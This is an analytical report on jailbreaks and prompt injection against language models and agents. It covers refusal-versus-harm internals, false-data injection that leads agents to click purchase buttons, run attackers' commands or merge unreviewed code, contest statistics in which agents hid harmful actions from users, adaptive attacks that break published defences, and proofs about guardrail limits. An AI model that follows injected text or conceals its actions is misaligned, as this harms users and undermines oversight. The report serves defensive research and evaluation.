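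At the end of the request, the vectors grouped mainly by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model answered were mostly in the same group as harmful requests it refused. At the last token before the answer, the vectors grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were grouped with the refused harmful ones. The special tokens between the two positions evidently matter for refusal, because removing them lowered the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2-7B.

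Zhao's group then extracted a direction for each property. For harmfulness, it is the difference between two averages at the end of the request:

v = mean(vectors of harmful requests) − mean(vectors of harmless requests)

The refusal direction is the same kind of difference between refused and accepted requests, measured just before the answer. To test whether the two directions do different things, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so judging a request harmful now required a word of agreement. Pushing the vectors of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's judgement, whereas the refusal direction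 mainly produced words of refusal.

Jailbreaks that used meaningless strings or ready-made templates usually suppressed the refusal signal, and in some cases the harm signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues also used the harm signal as a detector and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model. On Qwen2-7B, their detector caught 75% of successful persuasion attacks, while the filter caught 17.8%. For templates, the detector caught 53.5% and the filter caught 91.4%. The harm signal inside the model can therefore often, but not always, be used to detect successful jailbreaks.

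*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reported the same separation in five model families and compared three disguises in detail on Llama-3.1-8B. A persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Presenting the request as computer code lowered both signals. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. The reworded prompts also succeeded, so a weak refusal signal before the answer cannot be the cause of every jailbreak.

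Chua and colleagues also measured the signals while the model was writing. The harm signal returned strongly for the persona and the rewording, and more weakly for the code. It came too late to change an answer the model had already begun. Training that ties the two signals together before and during the answer cut the average attack success rate by more than a factor of four on each of the two main models, without increasing over-refusal.

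*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that the signs of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. But these signs appear mainly when researchers insert, partway through the answer, the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The answer's own tokens carry a much weaker signal. In ordinary use, the special tokens appear only before the answer starts, which may partly explain why refusal is shallow.

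These comparisons leave open whether the loss of the signal causes the model to comply. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this for role-play. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured the average difference between the two sets of vectors, with the role-play (δ) and without it (r). Their score,

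ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

is near one if the role-play leaves the difference intact and near zero if it removes it. In successful attacks on three model families, the difference stayed strong at the request and shrank at the tokens that introduce the answer. When the researchers added the lost difference back at those tokens, without changing the prompt, the models refused again. This is direct evidence of cause.

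Their experiments also help explain why developers struggle to patch role-plays. They divided each role-play into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that had little effect alone could have a large one alongside the others, so testing the parts separately can miss a dangerous combination.

Other methods point to the same separation. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that several abilities, including producing harmful content and detecting it, depend on largely different sets of weights. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) distinguished attention heads that detect harm from heads that carry out the refusal.

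These studies are recent, but their models are mostly small or from 2024. Chua's group extended its analysis to models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, also from 2024, while *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used models of only 1.5 to 3.8 billion. Outside researchers cannot inspect the leading closed models of 2026 in this way. The separation may well exist in them too, but the published experiments do not establish it.

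### False facts instead of commands

An attacker can target an AI agent without making a forbidden request or injecting a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that plant false facts in text the agent reads. The agent then acts on those facts while doing what its user asked.

When an agent reads an email, its software supplies the sender's address and the message in one block of text, with punctuation to mark where each part begins. The email service vouches for the address, while anyone can write anything in the message. If the message contains text formatted like a further email from a colleague, the model may treat it as a real one. Choi's group writes the difference from an injected command roughly as follows, where I is the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's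 text:

Injected command: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

Injected data: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In both cases the attacker can write only in U. An injected command works as if the attacker had written it in the instructions, and injected data as if the attacker had written it in the trusted records. Zhang and colleagues also use "data injection" for hidden lists of skills in CVs, but these are different because a screening model correctly reads them as the candidate's own claims.

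The forged formatting does not have to be exact. A conventional program follows strict rules about punctuation, but a model only estimates where one record ends and the next begins. With GPT-5.2, forgeries with several kinds of incorrect punctuation worked about as well as the default forgery.

The researchers demonstrated three attacks on real products. A planted product review made browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, press "Buy Now" when they were trying to open more reviews. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a comment with a forged author line passed for advice from a project's maintainer. When told to apply the maintainer's fix, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran the attacker's command instead. A command was the kind of content the user had asked for, but the comment was false about who wrote it. In the third attack, the description of a proposed code change included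 a false record of a review, and the agents merged code they had never examined.

Most of these products require the user's approval before acting. But Claude in Chrome did not specify which element it was about to click, and the coding agents' stated reasons for each step were based on the false facts. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack and that he knew of no fix. The outlet found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

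To test defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 injections of false data to AgentDojo, which already had 935 command injections, and tested an agent running on GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, the command injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the false-data injections 49.1%. The developer's training against injected commands had evidently worked, but it gave little protection against false data.

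The added defences that look for commands failed in similar ways. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter on incoming text, flagged 326 of the 935 commands and none of the 108 data injections, which contain nothing resembling an order to the agent. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 data injections through, because pressing a button to see more reviews is a sensible step for an agent summarising reviews. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one.

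Better separation of instructions from data would not solve the problem either. The instruction hierarchy gives a whole tool result one rank, and ASIDE would rotate every token in it the same way, so the sender's address and the message would carry the same mark. Some defences do limit the attack because they draw a boundary within the data, either by tracking the origin of each value in software or by adding random labels that an attacker cannot guess.

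### Whether more capable models see through disguises

A more capable model should be better at detecting that a story is a pretext. But it can also read more encodings and follow more complicated instructions, so it can interpret more disguised requests. Wei and colleagues found evidence of both effects in 2023. The table gives the share of the 32 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Form of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
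|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 3% |
| Role-play with an amoral character | 97% | 75% |
| Role-play of a "developer mode" | 78% | 53% |
| Malicious persona in the system prompt | 88% | 53% |
| Base64 encoding | 3% | 34% |

GPT-4 resisted the role-plays better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was far more vulnerable to encoding. Encoded requests failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly because it could not make sense of the text, and 91% of its responses to them were too confused to classify. The attacks that combined several methods worked best on GPT-4 and also failed on the weaker model. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 more effective safety training, so its better resistance to role-play is not necessarily due to its greater capability.

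Choi's results can be used to compare newer models, because they cover a smaller and a larger one from each of three developers. The figures are the success rates of data injection in short tests without added defences.

| Smaller and larger model | Web pages | Structured records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 60.0% and 33.3% | 37.3% and 34.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 3 Pro | 93.3% and 33.3% | 43.3% and 31.3% |
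| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 | 100% and 100% | 40.3% and 41.8% |

The larger Claude and Gemini models did better than the smaller ones, especially on web pages, but GPT-5.2 did no better than its smaller version. How much further models can improve depends on the format. In the structured records, the software writes quotation marks inside a message differently from those that structure the record, so a careful enough reader could always tell them apart. The web agents make no such distinction, so a planted entry can look exactly like a genuine one. A better model can still use context, such as two buttons with the same number, to detect a planted entry, but only without certainty.

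Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity". A cheap filter that cannot decode Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it. A filter as capable as the model will recognise more disguises, but it costs more.

Recognizing a harmful request is only part of refusing it. If recognition and refusal are also separate in larger models, a model that sees through a disguise still needs training to refuse what it recognizes as harmful, including partway through an answer. Developers have to extend that training to each new kind of input as models learn to read it. In 2023, GPT-4 could not reliably follow requests in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues expected that a successor might.

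## How often do attacks succeed, in tests and in use?

In a public contest whose results appeared in March 2026, 0.5% of the prompt injections tried against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. On a benchmark of stronger attacks, the success rate against the same model was 4.7% with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. These figures don't conflict, because an attack success rate depends on who is attacking, how many times they can try and what counts as a success.

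### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. If p is 0.1%, it is about 10%. An attacker needs roughly 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success, or 69 in the first case and 693 in the second. Cutting p tenfold means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. This helps a lot if each failure could get the attacker's account closed, but not much if a program can make the attempts overnight.

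Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs contests and tests for attacks on AI. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
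| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts but far off at a hundred, probably because some of the benchmark's scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average rate is then 1%, so the formula predicts that a hundred attempts would succeed at least once in 63% of scenarios, but the actual figure would be 43%. The formula overstates the attacker's chances whenever difficulty varies like this. It can understate them when the attacker learns from each failure, because p then rises with each attempt.

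An attacker with no particular victim in mind can try many people once each. If he emails an injection to 100,000 people whose assistants each have a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is 200, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

### Defences against an attacker who knows them

A test that uses a fixed list of old attacks shows only how well a defence handles those attacks. An attacker targeting a particular product will study it, try attacks and revise them based on the results. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer builds or revises it with knowledge of the defence.

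In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested adaptive attacks on 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them, kept the best and revised those. Some of their attack programs used the model's gradients. In others, a language model wrote the attacks and either learned from its successes by reinforcement learning or supplied the mutations for an evolutionary search. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

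| Defence | What it does | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore orders in a data field | Every case tested |
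| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text for attacks | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

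The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the agent benchmark, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate.

The MELON defence was easier to get past when the attacker had its design. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside text probably caused it. The search program got past this check 76% of the time without access to the design. When the researchers gave it the design, it soon found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

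Many of the injections that got past the filters read like ordinary office notes about company procedure, with no obvious attempt to override anything. A filter strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The study's conditions favoured the attacker. Its attack programs had large computing budgets, and those attacking filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial product need not reveal. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, so they did not measure how much effort this took. They also tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the table cannot be used to rank them. The study describes the delimiter version of Spotlighting, which its inventors had advised against, so the result is weaker evidence about datamarking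 or encoding.

The human testers did better than the programs, despite having fewer advantages. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. Only one of the several hundred participants had to succeed for a case to count, but a popular product may have far more people than that trying to break it.

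### What the public contests found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplace scenarios with explicit rules. In one scenario, a medical assistant had to avoid showing one patient's records to another patient. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and got an agent to break its rules more than 62,000 times, a success rate of about 3.4%. Every model failed repeatedly, and at least one attack succeeded in every scenario.

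Zou and colleagues found that indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. They then made a benchmark of 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single attack succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attacks the rate approached 100% for most models. These rates are higher than those in the contest because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model.

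A second contest tested only indirect injection and also required attackers to hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the injection. The attacker succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer concealed it.

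The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 produced about 60 successes, and attackers got past it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts on every model, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

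These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack counted as successful only if the model's answer also met the concealment criteria. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer met those criteria about 24% of the time, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action, its answer met them about 53% of the time, which implies that it took the action in about 16% of attempts.

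Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over participants with very different levels of skill, and a few of them accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert with the same information would probably succeed more often than the average, so the rates are not an upper limit for determined attackers.

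When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. An attacker with access to the victim's product could therefore practise in private and send only an injection that had worked. The chance of success on the first message the victim receives could then be far above 0.5%, though it would probably be below one half because the victim's request and files would differ from those the attacker practised on.

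Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, with success rates of 44% to 81% depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The most successful class of attack imitated the model's own reasoning, as in the role confusion experiments of Ye and colleagues. These attacks worked in 4.3% of attempts, although the organisers had turned reasoning off for most of the models.

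More capable models were not consistently harder to attack. Dziemian's group compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test and found only a weak correlation (r = −0.31), which could easily be due to chance. The developer mattered more. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although the two models had similar science scores.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest site in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money and a focus on agents, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

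### Figures for the models of 2026

Anthropic publishes the success rates of prompt injection attacks in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which gives a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. According to TechFeed, the test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic developed the test with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI, because Claude models had nearly reached the top score on the benchmark from the 2025 contest.

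In late 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its own results for many developers' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers injections and jailbreaks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the main injection results. The table combines these injection results with Anthropic's figures.

| Model | Attack | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Published by |
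|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | Indirect injection | 15 | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 15 | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Prompt injection | 15 | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Prompt injection | 15 | 2.5% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Prompt injection | 15 | 94.3% | Gray Swan |
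| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak, chemical weapons | 1 | 1.4% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Jailbreak, chemical weapons | 1 | 5.7% | Gray Swan |

The best and worst models differ widely. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports an injection rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model. Someone who builds an agent on one of these models cannot assume it resists injections as well as the leading closed models.

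OpenAI reports the share of attacks resisted. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives October 2026 scores of 99.99% against direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second score is for single attempts, 2.87% of them succeeded. The 2.0% figure for Opus 5 allows 15 attempts. At OpenAI's rate, 15 independent attempts would have a 35% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's attacks may have been harder, so the comparison does not show which model is safer.

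The success rate of a fixed set of attacks can also fall sharply on a new model when the attacker has not adapted to that model. On Anthropic's benchmark, single attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that in a separate coding test, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts on the same model with reasoning turned on, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. The two tests also used different tasks, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

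The setting can matter just as much. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A company that deploys an agent needs the figure for the setting where it will be used.

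Anthropic's most striking result is for browsers, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is strong evidence of progress. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent encounters, up to 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at a 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, and attackers will look for situations the test left out.

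Developers have an incentive to choose tests that flatter their models, and security vendors benefit from showing that every model is vulnerable. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, describes the company's benchmark as the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for that model. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and controls what it publishes. Gray Swan also has commercial ties to AI companies, which have sponsored its contests. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, though its Nemotron model came last on injection.

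Developers are also automating attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announced a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models, partly because OpenAI's newest models had reached the top scores on commonly used tests. Nasr and colleagues recommend this general approach because training against a fixed list of attacks had failed to protect against new ones. But if a developer builds an attacker and trains a model against it, a high score against that attacker is weaker evidence of security than a high score against one the model has never seen.

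### How long a jailbreak takes to find

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is often more informative than the share of attempts that succeed. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker has to find it only once.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts work with the leading companies and attack their safeguards before criminals do. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions with roughly the same accuracy as similar models without safeguards.

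Some systems have become harder to attack. The institute compared two models released six months apart and looked for universal jailbreaks for requests about biological weapons. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second.

The difference is partly because the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first model, but needed a new jailbreak for the second. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes, as long as the company hadn't yet blocked it. Seven hours is also not much time for a well-funded group with the right expertise, though the institute would expect a novice to take far longer.

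The improvement is uneven. Some recent models had no effective protection against basic, widely available jailbreaks, and even a well-defended model was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. In data from the 2025 contest, a model's capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

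Open-weight models are especially hard to protect. Anyone who runs one can remove its refusal training with cheap, basic techniques or turn off the filters around it. The developer also cannot fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

### What dedicated filters achieved

The institute links the progress against biological misuse to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained the first version of these filters. The "constitution" is a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content. Anthropic uses it to generate many artificial examples, varies them so that the filters see the same content in many forms, and adds a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data.

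One classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the model's answer as it appears. The output classifier is useful against disguised requests. A role-play or a meaningless string may get the model to start answering, but the answer still has to contain the forbidden information, so the classifier can stop it partway through. This partly makes up for refusal training that mainly affects the first few words of an answer. An attacker can respond by asking for the answer in a disguised form, so the input classifier checks for attempts to evade the output classifier.

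Anthropic had people attack an early version for thousands of hours, which is a more demanding test than trying a list of old jailbreaks. None of them found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on most of the test questions. Because partial successes did not count, this result does not show that every jailbreak failed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version with three main changes. The classifier reads the answer together with the conversation, because an answer in disguised language can look harmless by itself. A check that needs little computation runs on all traffic, and a more demanding one runs only on what the first check flags. The system also uses probes on the model's internal vectors, where Zhao and colleagues had found signs of harm that sometimes remained even when a jailbreak succeeded. According to the developers,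 the system is robust enough for commercial use and keeps costs and false alarms within acceptable limits.

The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system, but that finding covers models up to October 2025, so it does not directly contradict this claim about the later version. The claim also does not extend to every kind of misuse, because these filters protect against the categories their developers chose. Companies have concentrated on weapons, where fewer legitimate users need the forbidden answers.

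Success rates also leave out the harmless requests that such filters block, as the one on Opus 5 often did in Jordan's tests.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers discovered most of the well-known attacks on commercial products and reported them to the manufacturers. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents. Cross describes how an indirect injection could make Copilot leak data without the user doing anything. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that a widely used product was vulnerable to serious data theft, although no theft is known to have happened.

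The false-data attacks by Choi and colleagues on browser and coding agents also had no known use outside research. In July 2025 another researcher showed how hidden text in an email could turn a summary by Google's Gemini into a phishing message. Two security specialists interviewed by IT Brew (2025) had not yet seen attackers use this method. Their experience reflects conditions more than a year ago, and agents have since gained access to far more tools.

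In a study of real CVs, Zhang and colleagues found that people outside research hide text from human readers to influence AI systems. The study does not show how many of the hidden passages changed a hiring decision. Attempts are much easier to count than successes because anyone with the files can search for hidden text, but measuring its effect requires access to the system that read it.

There is evidence that jailbreaks have caused real harm. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in attacks on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. The operators had divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and claimed to be a security company carrying out defensive tests. Both methods also work in the laboratory.

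### What under-reporting could hide

Victims can report an injection only if they notice it. In the 2026 contest, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final answer showed no sign of the harmful action. The agent's log would still record the action, but few users read a long list of tool calls when the assistant appears to have done what they asked. A contract deadline missed because of an injection would look like an ordinary mistake by the user or the software.

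Investigators may also fail to trace a breach to prompt injection. If an injection in an email makes an agent send out a password and a thief uses it a month later, the company might discover the break-in but never connect it to the email. Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million. That average can include only breaches that someone has traced to an injection, and it doesn't show how common such breaches are.

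Jailbreaks are even harder for outsiders to count. The immediate result is text on the user's screen, and any harm happens later and elsewhere. The company that runs the model may have a record of the conversation, but it has commercial reasons to say little about its failures. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company has a record.

Published counts can also be too high. A filter's tally of blocked "attacks" may include researchers' tests, jokes and false alarms, and the companies that publish such tallies often sell the filters.

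For these reasons, nobody can calculate a success rate for attacks in ordinary use, because nobody knows how many attacks people attempt or how many succeed. The contest rates are not a substitute. Participants knew more about their targets than most attackers do, and every scenario contained an attack, whereas an agent at work may read thousands of emails and web pages without encountering one.

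## Has it been proved that no safeguard can be complete?

In several papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers claim to have proved that every possible safeguard must fail. No number of experiments could establish this, because each experiment tests only particular safeguards.

A system that refuses every request never lets an attack through, so a theorem that some attack always succeeds can hold only if it requires the system to be useful. The theorem must also specify what the safeguard can examine, how much computing it can do and what counts as a failure. The papers differ widely on these points, and their results are less alike than their titles suggest.

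### An argument from Gödel

The most prominent claim is from Vassilev, whose paper on guardrails appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. His employer, NIST, announced it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic whose proofs a machine can check leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev adapts a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million identical letters, but a program that prints a million random letters almost certainly can't be much shorter than the text itself. K(x) denotes the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs the text x.

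Vassilev argues that a policy blocks infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. He also assumes there is a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it comes with a correct proof.

For a large number n, there are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one text. Γ is infinite, so infinitely many blocked prompts x have K(x) > n.

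A program S can then go through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. As soon as the checker accepts a proof that some blocked prompt x has K(x) > n, S outputs x and stops. The code of S is the same for every n except for n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, S is about 10,020 bits long.

If S ever stopped, it would output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. But S is itself much shorter than a million bits. Since the checker accepts only correct proofs, S must run for ever. The checker therefore cannot prove any of the infinitely many true statements of the form K(x) > n.

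From this Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

### Whether some prompt always gets through

The argument is sound up to that last step if a program can list the blocked prompts. But the unprovable truths concern the length of programs, not harm. Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb and then adds ten million random letters. The checker cannot prove that no short program produces the whole text, but a filter can still block it because of the first sentence.

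The same proof works if Γ is the set of even numbers. That set is infinite and a program can list it, so for a large enough n, infinitely many even numbers have K(x) > n and the checker cannot prove this for any of them. Yet a program can recognize every even number by its last digit. Vassilev also reuses the proof for the set of all prompts, including harmless ones, to argue that there are truths no AI system can verify.

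The proof also doesn't cover prompts that get through. Vassilev defines Γ as the prompts that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks. S searches only in Γ, which by definition excludes any prompt that evades the policy.

Γ could instead mean the prompts that the policy ought to block, whether or not it does. But S still has to list them. If a program can list all the forbidden prompts, a checker could confirm that any one of them is forbidden by finding it on the list. On this reading, the argument depends on the ability it is supposed to rule out.

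The claim that Γ is infinite has a related weakness. Vassilev takes a forbidden prompt, puts a harmless remark about the weather in front of it, and assumes that the policy blocks the longer version too. If the remark got the prompt past the policy, that would be a jailbreak, and the longer prompt would not belong to Γ.

A policy of refusing every prompt is a counterexample to the conclusion. Γ then contains all prompts, and the proof still produces its unprovable truths, but the system answers none of the prompts. Requiring the system to be useful would exclude this policy, but no step of the proof uses that requirement.

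Vassilev has a separate theorem for systems that limit the length of a prompt, as real ones do. In one of its two cases, some program of n bits or fewer can output each blocked prompt x, so K(x) > n is false for every blocked prompt. He counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker does not prove K(x) > n, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove.

A better choice of n would probably avoid that case. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a limit of a million tokens allows a prompt of about 32 million bits, which is long enough to include prompts whose shortest program is much longer than S. But the repaired theorem would still be about the length of programs.

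If prompts have a maximum length and each has a right answer, a complete filter exists in principle. It is a table that lists every possible prompt with the correct decision. Nobody could compile this table, and Vassilev rightly notes that the Earth does not have the resources to test every string that fits in a modern model's input. That argument is about limited resources and doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems.

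Vassilev's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails does not depend on the theorem either. Tests against adaptive attackers support this advice.

A filter that sees only the words must make a mistake when an honest user and a criminal send identical requests.

### Programs that nobody can classify

Undecidability does limit a safeguard that has to judge programs. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this to agents that write and run code. It treats two programs that compute the same thing as equally dangerous, however different their code looks, so no guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

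They also show that nobody can predict in general whether an agent will do something dangerous. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program p on the user's input and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. The agent is unsafe on an input exactly when p finishes on it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. So for some choices of p, no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether this agent is safe.

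*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers above two and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but the conjecture is unproven, so nobody can certify that the program is safe. Pérez-Acle tested it for up to a million steps and saw no forbidden action. Such a test can catch a forbidden action that occurs while the program is being watched, but it can't rule out a later one.

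A limit on running time removes the undecidability, because the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation up to the limit and see what it does. This can be very slow, and Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for agents with bounded memory and running time. The safety of such agents is decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method and most specialists doubt that one exists.

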